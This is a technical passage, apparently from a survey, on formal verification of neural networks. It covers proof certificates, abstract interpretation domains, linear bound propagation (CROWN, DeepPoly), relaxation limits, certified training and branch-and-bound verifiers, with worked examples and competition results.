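The goal is to prove that the output o cannot be −2 or less. PICID assumes o ≤ −2 and looks for a contradiction. It writes b₁ = i₁ − i₂ and b₂ = 2i₂ + i₃ for the inputs of the two ReLUs, and f₁ and f₂ for their outputs. It also defines a₁ = f₁ − b₁ and a₂ = f₂ − b₂, the amounts by which the ReLUs raise their inputs. These amounts are never negative, and each is zero when its neuron is active.

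PICID then splits on the phase of the first neuron. If this neuron is active, then a₁ = 0 and the certificate consists of five multipliers.

| Equation | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| i₁ − i₂ − b₁ = 0 | 1 | i₁ − i₂ − b₁ |
| 2i₂ + i₃ − b₂ = 0 | −1 | −2i₂ − i₃ + b₂ |
| f₂ − f₁ − o = 0 | −1 | −f₂ + f₁ + o |
| f₁ − b₁ − a₁ = 0 | −1 | −f₁ + b₁ + a₁ |
| f₂ − b₂ − a₂ = 0 | 1 | f₂ − b₂ − a₂ |

In the sum of the last column, every b and f cancels, which leaves

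i₁ − 3i₂ − i₃ + a₁ − a₂ + o = 0

On the left side, i₁ is at most 1, a₁ is 0, and o is at most −2, while i₂, i₃ and a₂ are at least 0 and can only lower the total. The left side is therefore at most 1 − 2 = −1, so setting it equal to zero gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1.

If the first neuron is inactive, f₁ = 0, and the third equation alone gives another contradiction. Multiplied by −1, it becomes −f₂ + f₁ + o = 0. Since f₂ is at least 0 and o is at most −2, the left side is at most −2 and can't equal 0. Both cases lead to contradictions, so the claim holds.

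The learned clause also comes from the certificate for the active case. Only one bound in that certificate, a₁ = 0, comes from a choice of phase, so the clause is "the first neuron is not active". This is trivial after a single choice, but after thirty choices the clause would include only the phases whose bounds were used in the contradiction.

A full proof is a tree of cases with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced such proofs for Marabou, with a checker that mainly goes through the tree and adds up equations. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), which extends the method to simplified networks, tree size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*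 (2025) removes facts that the verifier derived but never needed. This made proofs 37% to 82% smaller but increased running time by 7% to 20%. PICID uses a variant of the same procedure to shorten its clauses.

### How much detail a proof contains

PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs, and an independent program called Carcara checks them with exact arithmetic. Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. They used ACAS Xu and three other competition benchmarks, with networks of 64 to 1,024 neurons. On queries without a counterexample that all the tools solved, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times faster, depending on the benchmark.

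More than 99% of PICID's proofs were valid, not counting those that Carcara could not finish checking. Without parallel solving, 500 of 504 proofs were valid. Three of the four flawed proofs came from CERSYVE, a benchmark of only 20 queries on which rounding errors are a particular problem. Carcara rejected two of these proofs outright. The others contained "holes", steps that PICID had marked as unproven because its multipliers failed a preliminary check. In one CERSYVE query, PICID reported that no counterexample existed although Marabou had found one. The proof had holes, which showed where the mistake could have occurred.

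NeuralSAT can also produce proofs, but less detailed ones. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), by the developers of NeuralSAT, describes a format that lists only the combinations of phases the verifier ruled out, without multipliers to show why each is impossible. The checker therefore has to build an optimisation problem for each combination and use Gurobi to confirm that the problem has no solution. Because the format does not depend on how a verifier computes its bounds, α,β-CROWN can use it too. On 400 problems with networks of up to 3,920 neurons, NeuralSAT and this checker completed 363 within 1,000 seconds each, while Marabou and its checker completed 70. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with roughly 20,000 for a leading verifier, but anyone who relies on it must also trust Gurobi, a large commercial program that uses floating-point arithmetic.

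Those 400 problems did not include ACAS Xu, where Isac and colleagues compared the tools on 180 queries:

| | Marabou with Alethe proofs | PICID | PICID, parallel | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties proved | 82 | 95 | 110 | 135 |
| Proofs that passed the check | 82 | 94 | 98 | 58 |
| Average checking time on shared queries, in seconds | 395 | 114 | 288 | 731 |

NeuralSAT proved the most properties, but it failed to produce a proof file for 55 of them, and the checker ran out of time or memory on another 22. PICID verifies more slowly, partly because it leaves out the leading verifiers' fast bounding methods, whose reasoning is hard to write down in small steps. Its certificates also do not cover preprocessing, which simplifies a query before the search begins, so the 54 queries it settled at that stage across the four benchmarks have no proof. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification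 Proofs* suggests using fast methods while a network is in development and switching to methods that produce easily checked proofs once all its properties hold.

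## Did abstract interpretation transfer?

Abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in the late 1970s, runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. It transferred to neural networks more directly than SMT solving did. The fast bounding step in α,β-CROWN and similar verifiers is a form of abstract interpretation, although some of its developers started from optimisation rather than program analysis.

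### Computing with sets

The values a variable can take may form a set of any shape, so an analyser encloses them in a shape from a simple family, known as an abstract domain. Intervals are the simplest domain. Each operation f in the program then needs a counterpart F that works on shapes, and F is sound if it satisfies this condition:

for every shape A and every x in A, F(A) contains f(x)

For intervals, the counterpart of addition turns [a, b] and [c, d] into [a + c, b + d]. The counterpart of ReLU turns [a, b] into [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)], which is exact because ReLU never decreases. If each counterpart is sound, so is any chain of them, which lets a designer check soundness one operation at a time. If part of the final shape violates the property, either the property fails or the shape is too large, and the analysis can't tell which.

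Loops make this harder. In the division program, q starts at 0 and grows by 1 in each pass, so an interval analysis computes [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on without end. Analysers stop this with widening, which substitutes infinity for a bound that keeps growing. The result, [0, ∞), is a fixpoint, meaning that another pass adds nothing to it. It is also an inductive invariant that nobody had to supply, though a weak one because it only guarantees that q is never negative.

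A feedforward network has no loops, so the analysis goes through each layer once and needs no fixpoint iteration or widening. It also needs fewer kinds of abstract domain. Urban and Miné report that Astrée uses over 40 abstract domains, and the wider literature includes domains for pointers and data structures, which networks lack. The main remaining choice is the numeric domain, which determines how much the analysis records about the relations between neurons.

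### The small network in three domains

Intervals do not capture these relations, so for the small network they give the upper bound of 2 already seen with Reluplex, which is too loose to prove "at most 1.5". The output could be 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once, but intervals cannot rule this out.

A domain of linear bounds expresses each neuron's limits as linear functions of the input. The upper lines of Planet's triangles, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, are such bounds. They sum to 1, so the proof here takes one addition rather than a linear program.

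Zonotopes are another domain that records relations. A zonotope describes each neuron as a constant plus multiples of noise terms, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Neurons can share noise terms, and this is how the domain represents values that rise and fall together. If x = e₁, the two neurons become

ReLU(x) = ¼ + ½e₁ + ¼e₂

ReLU(−x) = ¼ − ½e₁ + ¼e₃

The new terms e₂ and e₃ cover the error from replacing a bent line with a straight strip. The shared term e₁ cancels in the sum, leaving ½ + ¼e₂ + ¼e₃, which lies between 0 and 1.

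| Domain | Bounds on ReLU(x) | Bounds on the output | Proves "at most 1.5"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 | no |
| Zonotopes | x/2 and (x + 1)/2 | 0 and 1 | yes |
| Linear bounds | 0 and (x + 1)/2 | 0 and 1 | yes |

### Linear bounds for any ReLU

Only unstable neurons need approximation. If the input b of such a neuron lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then for any slope α between 0 and 1,

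α·b ≤ ReLU(b) ≤ u·(b − l)/(u − l)

The upper line is the same as in Planet's triangle. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be chosen freely. Setting α = u/(u − l) makes the two lines parallel, which gives a zonotope.

According to Urban and Miné, the first verifier to use abstract interpretation on neural networks was AI2, which Gehr and colleagues presented in 2018. It could use intervals, zonotopes or polyhedra. Polyhedra are shapes defined by any set of linear inequalities, so they are more precise than intervals but require much more computation. Zonotopes were a good compromise between precision and computation. With them, AI2 took less than ten seconds on average to prove local robustness to pixel brightening for networks with up to 18,000 hidden neurons. Their advantage over intervals was smaller on the largest networks for colour photographs.

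DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues presented in 2019, no longer required the lines to be parallel. It uses α = 0 when u ≤ −l and α = 1 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines. That area is u(u − l)/2 for α = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for α = 1.

### The same computation from another direction

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, approached the problem from machine learning. They wanted a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier give a different answer. Their method, CROWN, also bounds each neuron between two lines with independent slopes. It then works backwards from the output:

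1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons.
2. To get an upper bound on the output, replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. For a lower bound, do the reverse.
3. Substitute the affine map that produces these neurons' inputs, which gives a weighted sum of the layer before, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
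4. Find the largest or smallest value of this linear function over the allowed inputs, for which there is a simple formula.

The lines depend on l and u, and these come from the same procedure, applied to each hidden neuron from the first layer onwards.

The PICID example from the previous section shows the procedure at work. Its inputs lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

o = ReLU(2i₂ + i₃) − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

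The first ReLU is always active, so it equals 2i₂ + i₃. The input of the second lies between −1 and 1. For a lower bound on o, the negative weight calls for the second neuron's upper line:

o ≥ 2i₂ + i₃ − (i₁ − i₂ + 1)/2 = 2.5i₂ + i₃ − 0.5i₁ − 0.5 ≥ −1

This proves that o is always greater than −2, which PICID could prove only by splitting into two cases. An upper bound on o uses the lower line instead. Setting that line's slope α to 0 gives o ≤ 3, which is exact, while α = 1 gives only o ≤ 4. Later verifiers therefore treat these slopes as variables to optimise.

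*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) places DeepPoly and CROWN in one framework, as methods that bound each activation with one line above and one below and combine these bounds greedily, layer by layer. For ReLU networks, their core calculations are nearly the same. Singh and colleagues published DeepPoly at a programming languages conference and designed it to be sound for floating-point arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues published CROWN at a machine learning conference and extended it to quadratic bounds and other measures of distance between inputs.

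This calculation is fast. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN handles a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Urban and Miné describe a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that scales to 967,000 neurons.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Faster methods give looser bounds, and Salman and colleagues studied how much better relaxations could tighten them. They considered methods that enclose each activation function separately in a convex region (one with no dents or holes). For an unstable ReLU, the smallest such region is Planet's triangle. No method of this type can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the triangle at every neuron. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

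Other researchers had tried a dual approach, which replaces the network's equations with penalties for breaking them and searches for the penalties that give the best bound. Salman and colleagues prove that this bound equals that of the best layer-by-layer relaxation, even though the dual approach starts from the exact network. The result covers ReLU, sigmoid and several other activation functions.

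They then measured the barrier, using more than 22 years of processor time. One of the networks they tested classified handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Its training included attacks, which are inputs altered to cause errors. The table gives the share of test images for which some change of at most 0.1 per pixel causes an error, or for which the method could not rule out such an error.

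| Method | Network trained on attacks | Network trained with a relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (errors found) | 15.86% | 13.39% |
| Exact solver, up to one hour (not ruled out) | 34.37% | 14.45% |
| Best linear program (not ruled out) | 61.59% | 17.24% |
| Fast greedy bounds (not ruled out) | 71.34% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on attacks, the best possible relaxation of this type improved on the fast bounds by about ten percentage points but was still far from the exact solver's result. For the other network, whose training used a relaxation, even the fast bounds were within four points of the exact result.

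### Relaxations of several neurons

The barrier applies to methods that relate each ReLU's output only to its own input. The larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 shows what this leaves out. A network can compute it as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The true maximum is 1, but intervals give an upper bound of 2 and the triangle gives 1.5. Both miss the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which follows from x₁ ≤ 1. Adding x₂ to both sides gives the upper bound of 1. This inequality relates the neuron's output to x₂ individually, not only to the difference x₁ − x₂.

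Using a different ReLU network to compute this maximum would not help. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a result by Baader and colleagues that the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any such network. Intervals are looser, so they cannot either.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the barrier by relaxing individual neurons more tightly, and reports substantially better verification. k-ReLU instead relaxes several neurons jointly. Urban and Miné report that DeepPoly combined with k-ReLU took less than eight minutes on average for networks with up to 107,496 neurons.

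Mao and colleagues prove that even these relaxations have a limit. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first hidden layer with two neurons:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, the sum of two shifted copies of the small network N. The hidden layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). A convex region that contains the first two points must also contain (1, 1), where the output would be 0. So no relaxation that encloses each layer in a convex region can prove a lower bound above 0, however many neurons it considers together, even though the true minimum is 1.

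Mao and colleagues scale up such examples to prove a general theorem. For any bounded input region with flat sides and more than one point, and for any number T, there is a ReLU network for which the tightest layer-by-layer convex relaxation gives a bound that is wrong by at least T. Even if any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% can be relaxed together, some network still has an error of at least T. The proof inserts layers that copy their input, so that no group of layers relaxed together is long enough to connect the two parts that matter. They have formalised all their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

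They also prove that for every ReLU network, there is another that gives the same outputs on the same inputs and for which the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. This is not practical, because constructing that network requires the bounds the verifier is meant to compute. A complete verifier therefore has to combine relaxation with another technique, usually case splitting.

### Training a network so that the analysis succeeds

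When an analyser raises a false alarm about a program, engineers can improve the analyser or rewrite the program by hand. With a neural network, they can also train the network until the analysis succeeds, an approach with no common counterpart in program analysis. The bounds that the analysis computes are functions of the network's weights and have gradients almost everywhere, so training can tighten them in the same way that it reduces errors.

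The usual method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues introduced in 2018. For each training image, IBP passes a box of nearby images through the network. If the box has centre c and half-width r, an affine layer turns these into

centre W·c + b and half-width |W|·r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then acts on the two ends of each interval. At the output, IBP takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is an upper bound for every image in the box when IBP computes it from these scores.

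Adversarial training instead searches each box for an image that the network gets badly wrong, and trains on that image. The loss on that image is a lower bound on the worst loss in the box. Networks trained this way resist attacks but are hard to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried to verify several such networks with α,β-CROWN. Within 1,000 seconds, the verifier had not proved any of the networks robust on any of the first ten images.

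Training with IBP lowers accuracy, as the small network illustrates. Suppose its two neurons have output weights w₁ and w₂, both initially 1. Intervals bound the output by w₁ + w₂, although the true maximum is the larger of the two. Training against the interval bound could reduce both weights to 0.75, and intervals would then prove that the output is at most 1.5. But the network would compute 0.75·|x| instead of |x|, even though the original network's output never exceeded 1.5.

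Newer methods reduce this cost by combining the two kinds of training. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the two losses, and SABR applies IBP to a smaller box around an attack. Neither loss is a sound bound, but this does not affect the final proof, because a sound verifier checks the finished network. Melis and colleagues add a teacher, an adversarially trained network whose class probabilities the new network learns to reproduce on attacked images. They compare the two networks, which have the same architecture:

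| Images | ε | Ordinary accuracy, new network | Certified accuracy, new network | Ordinary accuracy, teacher | Accuracy under attack, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | 99.43% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 88.67% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 73.55% | 41.99% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 46.78% | 33.16% |

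Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proves that every image within ε of the original gets the correct class. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, obtaining this guarantee for about a third of the images lowers ordinary accuracy by almost 20 percentage points.

Some networks do better in particular cases. Melis and colleagues list 40.39% certified accuracy for SortNet on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. SortNet does not use ReLUs, and its design limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of designs that impose such limits, reports that doubling the training data adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and that the best network without a guarantee, trained on 300 million generated images, reaches 74% accuracy under attack on the same dataset.

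*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) shows that much of the apparent progress came from better settings rather than better methods. After Kaulen and colleagues tuned every method in the same way, MTL-IBP reached 30.67% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, above the figure in the table. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, plain IBP reached 35.35%, within half a point of the newest ReLU method. They conclude that progress has stalled for larger values of ε. They also note that researchers in this field commonly tune on the same test images they use to report results, as they did themselves in their main experiments. When they tuned on separate images, the results were almost always worse, so published accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

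### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Melis and colleagues report that training methods based on tighter linear relaxations consistently do worse than interval bound propagation (IBP), although Salman and colleagues had expected tighter estimates to give better results in all cases.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the difference to optimisation. Tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous, so that a tiny change in a weight changes the bound abruptly. Gradients don't reflect these jumps, so they are a poor guide for training. DeepPoly's rule for choosing slopes does this in the PICID example. The second neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, so the rule sets α = 0 and the upper bound on o is 3. If training raises the weight of i₁ from 1 to 1.001, u becomes larger than −l, the rule sets α = 1, and the bound jumps to 4. The interval bound stays at 3.

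The other explanation, from earlier work by Mao and colleagues, is that interval bounds are very loose on an ordinary network, but IBP training produces weights for which they are much closer to the true ranges. Training with other relaxations does not have this effect. A domain that is too imprecise to analyse an existing network can therefore be useful for training a new one, provided that constraining the weights does not reduce accuracy too much.

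This does not rule out better training with tighter domains. Mao and colleagues suggest relaxing several neurons jointly, since any function made of finitely many linear pieces can be computed by some network that these relaxations bound exactly. They leave open whether training could find such networks in practice.

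## Why did numerical optimization displace logical solvers?

The regular track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table also gives places from 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks. In both years, the tools ran on rented machines of equal cost.

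| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools, as in the year before, combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors (GPUs) with branch and bound. Branch and bound, which comes from numerical optimisation, computes a bound on a quantity and, where the bound is too loose, splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. The methods listed for the top three tools include no SMT solver or clause learning. The combination is also no longer hard to reproduce. Vibecheck's developers implemented it in two months with Claude Code,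 Anthropic's coding agent, mostly from published techniques.

### From a yes-or-no question to a minimum

An SMT solver decides whether a counterexample exists, while an optimiser looks for the smallest value of a function. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, turn the first problem into the second. They add layers to the network that compute a margin, which is positive where the property holds and negative where it fails. For the small network and the property "output at most 1.5", the margin is

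m(x) = 1.5 − N(x)

The function's minimum over [−1, 1] is 0.5, so the property holds. For a classifier, the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Layers that take maxima can express any combination of linear conditions joined by "and" and "or", so one search can handle a property that earlier tools had to split into several queries.

Any positive lower bound on the margin proves the property, and any input with a negative margin disproves it, so a verifier rarely has to compute the exact minimum. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, a bound also shows how close a failed attempt came, which helps guide the search.

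### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write an unstable ReLU with input b, output f and known bounds l ≤ b ≤ u as

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ u·a, f ≤ b − l·(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1

The first and third conditions force f = 0 when a = 0, and the second and fourth force f = b when a = 1, so a represents the neuron's phase. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the same conditions describe Planet's triangle relaxation. A general optimiser can therefore start from that relaxation and fix the phases one by one.

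Tjeng and colleagues' verifier was fast mostly because of the bounds l and u. They computed these bounds first with interval arithmetic, then solved linear programs only for neurons whose phase the intervals did not determine. When they replaced l and u with a single symmetric limit, −M and M, the average time per image on one digit classifier rose from 3.5 seconds to more than 75 minutes.

Their verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an image that makes a digit classifier mislabel it, although they took Reluplex's times from another paper. It also handled a network with 107,496 ReLUs, reaching its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. However, 73% of the images required no search because the network misclassified them unaltered.

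The number of unstable neurons predicted running time better than network size did. Two networks that classify digits each had 4,804 ReLUs. One, trained with a relaxation, had about 121 unstable neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds on average to verify. The other, trained on attacks, had about 546 and took 136 seconds.

### One step of branch and bound

On the small network, intervals show only that the output is between 0 and 2. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which decides nothing. Branch and bound now splits [−1, 1] at zero:

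| Inputs | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Output at most | Margin at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both halves have a positive margin, so the property holds. If the verifier had split at 0.6 instead, the output bound for the left part would have been 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, and that part would have needed another split.

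Mixed-integer solvers also search in this way, and Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex and Planet are special cases of the same method. The tools differ in how they split and how they bound. Seeing them as one method let Bunel and colleagues improve each part separately, which led to a new verifier called BaBSB.

| | Reluplex | Planet | BaBSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it splits | the phase of a ReLU | the phase of a ReLU | the range of one input |
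| How it chooses | a ReLU that needed many repairs | no ranking | the input whose split gives the best quick bound |
| Relaxation of an unstable ReLU | looser than the triangle, with f ≤ u on top | the triangle, built once | the triangle, rebuilt for each case |

On 188 ACAS Xu queries, with one processor core, BaBSB settled 98.4% within an hour each, while Reluplex settled 79.3% within two hours. BaBSB averaged 1.8 seconds per case, compared with 0.3 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but it needed far fewer cases. Much of the gain came from rebuilding the triangles after each split, because l and u are then closer together and the triangles shrink. A variant that split phases as Planet does, but rebuilt the triangles each time, clearly outperformed Planet. Choosing well which input to split reduced the number of cases by another factor of ten. On a shallower network that predicts vehicle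 collisions, Reluplex and Planet were already very fast.

Splitting inputs suits ACAS Xu, but a small colour photograph has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore splits only on neuron phases. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports a way of choosing which neurons to split that succeeds on convolutional networks where earlier methods often failed. α,β-CROWN can split on either inputs or phases, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how it splits inputs for control problems.

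### Replacing the linear program

BaBSB still solves linear programs for every case. *Fast and Complete* (2020) instead uses bound propagation on massively parallel hardware, and reports speedups of up to five times over the best verifiers of the time. Bound propagation alone gives looser bounds than the best linear program, so the method, known as α-CROWN, tunes the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound on the margin.

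The PICID example is o = ReLU(2i₂ + i₃) − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), with inputs between 0 and 1. The upper bound on o is 3 + α, where α is the slope of the line that bounds the second neuron from below. Gradient descent on this bound lowers α to 0, which gives a bound of 3. A large network has one such slope for every unstable neuron, and the tool adjusts them all together.

Bound propagation has a second weakness, which appears after a split. Suppose the verifier makes the second neuron active. Then i₁ ≥ i₂, and the output is 3i₂ + i₃ − i₁. Its largest value over the whole box is 4, which is worse than the bound before the split. But that value occurs at i₁ = 0 and i₂ = i₃ = 1, which violates i₁ ≥ i₂. A linear program would include this condition, but plain bound propagation cannot.

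*Beta-CROWN* (2021) adds the condition through a Lagrange multiplier, a number β that is at least 0. Since i₁ − i₂ is never negative in this case, adding β·(i₁ − i₂) can't make the right-hand side too small:

o ≤ 3i₂ + i₃ − i₁ + β·(i₁ − i₂) = (3 − β)·i₂ + i₃ + (β − 1)·i₁

| β | Upper bound on o |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 |

The true maximum is 3, so any β from 1 to 3 gives the exact answer. A badly chosen β loosens the bound but never makes it wrong. β-CROWN tunes α and β together, again by following gradients, and computes its bounds without a linear programming solver. Combined with branch and bound, it is a complete verifier, and it still works as a strong incomplete one if the user stops it early.

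### Cutting planes and clipping

An extra inequality can tighten a relaxation without excluding anything the network can do. Optimisers call such an inequality a cutting plane. In the mixed-integer version of the small network, u = 1 for both neurons, so f₁ ≤ a₁ and f₂ ≤ a₂. These conditions alone give an output of at most a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2. But the two neurons never both give a positive output, so the verifier may add

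a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1

and the output is then at most 1. Here, one cut does the work of the split at zero.

α,β-CROWN uses two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. GCP-CROWN brings general cutting planes into bound propagation, and BICCOS infers cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. If the search has ruled out every case in which two particular neurons are both active, then a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 holds for any counterexample that remains. An SMT solver would record the same fact as the clause "the first neuron or the second is inactive". Part of what clause learning offers has therefore returned to the leading numerical verifier as inequalities.

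Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-and-Verify*, use linear bounds that the verifier has already computed to discard parts of the input region. Take the PICID network again and the property "o is greater than −0.8". Bound propagation gave o ≥ 2.5i₂ + i₃ − 0.5i₁ − 0.5, so any counterexample must satisfy

2.5i₂ + i₃ ≤ 0.5i₁ − 0.3

Since i₁ is at most 1, the right-hand side is at most 0.2. Any counterexample must therefore have i₂ ≤ 0.08, i₃ ≤ 0.2 and i₁ ≥ 0.6, which leaves less than 1% of the original box. There, i₁ is always larger than i₂, so the second neuron becomes stable and the output is exactly 3i₂ + i₃ − i₁. This reaches its minimum of −1 at (1, 0, 0), so the verifier finds that counterexample without a split.

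Zhou and colleagues also use these constraints to tighten bounds inside the network. In some instances, clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%. α,β-CROWN's developers report that clipping more than halved both problem size and running time on a benchmark about the stability of neural network controllers.

None of this removes the exponential worst case. The 2026 competition includes a benchmark built from six image classifiers that their developer trained to be easy to verify. In preliminary tests with 10,000 queries per network, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of the 60,000 queries within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each. On one wide network, it failed to finish 14.3% of the queries. That network is more accurate on ordinary images than its narrower counterpart, but its certified accuracy is lower (60.3% against 66.0%), possibly because of the unfinished queries.

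### Which advantage mattered most?

Several explanations for the success of numerical methods are plausible, and they apply to different periods. The first improvement was better bounds. Tjeng et al. and Bunel et al. achieved their large gains over Reluplex with linear programs on CPUs, without large batches, so GPUs can't explain those gains.

GPUs help to explain what followed. Bound propagation through a layer consists mostly of multiplying large, dense matrices, which is what GPUs do best. The simplex algorithm changes a few variables at a time, and each change depends on the one before. In the 2026 competition, tools on GPU machines took the first eight places. But the competing tools differ in much more than hardware. PyRAT came third in 2025 on a machine without a GPU, ahead of CORA, which had one. NNV, fifth in both years, uses its GPU only for a method with probabilistic guarantees.

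GPUs also suit searches that can process many cases at once. The cases in branch and bound are independent, so α,β-CROWN bounds them together in a batch. Clause learning suits GPUs less well because its benefit comes from using one failed case to guide what the solver tries next, and a solver that starts thousands of cases together chooses them all before any has failed. The fivefold speedup in *Fast and Complete* comes from batching, parallel hardware and bounds that need less computation, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

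Batching is easier because any valid α and β give a sound bound, apart from rounding errors. Every case can therefore take the same small number of gradient steps and then stop, whereas a search that relies on solving each linear program must wait for the slowest one. The bounds are looser, as the experiments by Salman and colleagues showed, but more splitting can make up for this if each case takes little enough computation.

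The evidence is weakest for the idea that networks have too little Boolean structure for clause learning. Reluplex and Planet both analysed conflicts and performed worse than BaBSB, which didn't analyse them, but they also had looser bounds, so the comparison doesn't show how much clause learning helped. The long clauses that Planet and NeuralSAT learned suggest that each conflict rules out less of the search space than it would in a typical hardware problem, but they don't show that clause learning is useless.

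Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple uses CROWN and α-CROWN bounds but never splits. In 2026, it found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties. It also ran without a GPU, so the lack of splitting does not account for the whole gap.

### How much did the logical methods lose?

Numerical optimization displaced the arithmetic of logical solvers more than their search methods. No leading tool decides its cases by exact simplex, as the general SMT solvers did. But NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, combines clause learning with bound propagation.

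NeuralSAT's fall to fourth place in 2026 is weak evidence about clause learning. Its developers entered the same code as in 2025, against new competitors and on more benchmarks. NeuralSAT still proved more properties than PyRAT, which finished above it. It also had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, compared with one for α,β-CROWN, and the scoring penalises wrong answers heavily.

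Ideas from logical solvers also continue to improve numerical ones. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, borrow a technique that SAT and SMT solvers use to choose a split. Before committing to a neuron, the verifier tries several candidates, follows each for two levels of splitting, and measures the effect. In Marabou, the measure is how many other neurons become stable. If a split settles p neurons in one branch and q in the other, its score is

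p·q/(p + q + 1)

A split that settles five neurons in each branch scores about 2.3, while one that settles nine in one branch and one in the other scores about 0.8. The formula scores balanced splits higher because the verifier has to finish both branches. These trials take a lot of computation, so Davis and colleagues use them only near the top of the search, where a poor choice affects every case below it.

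A trial split can also establish facts that hold in the whole case. For example, if a neuron is active in both branches, Marabou can fix its phase as active. Davis and colleagues did not use such facts in α,β-CROWN, where tighter bounds on one neuron can make later bounds looser.

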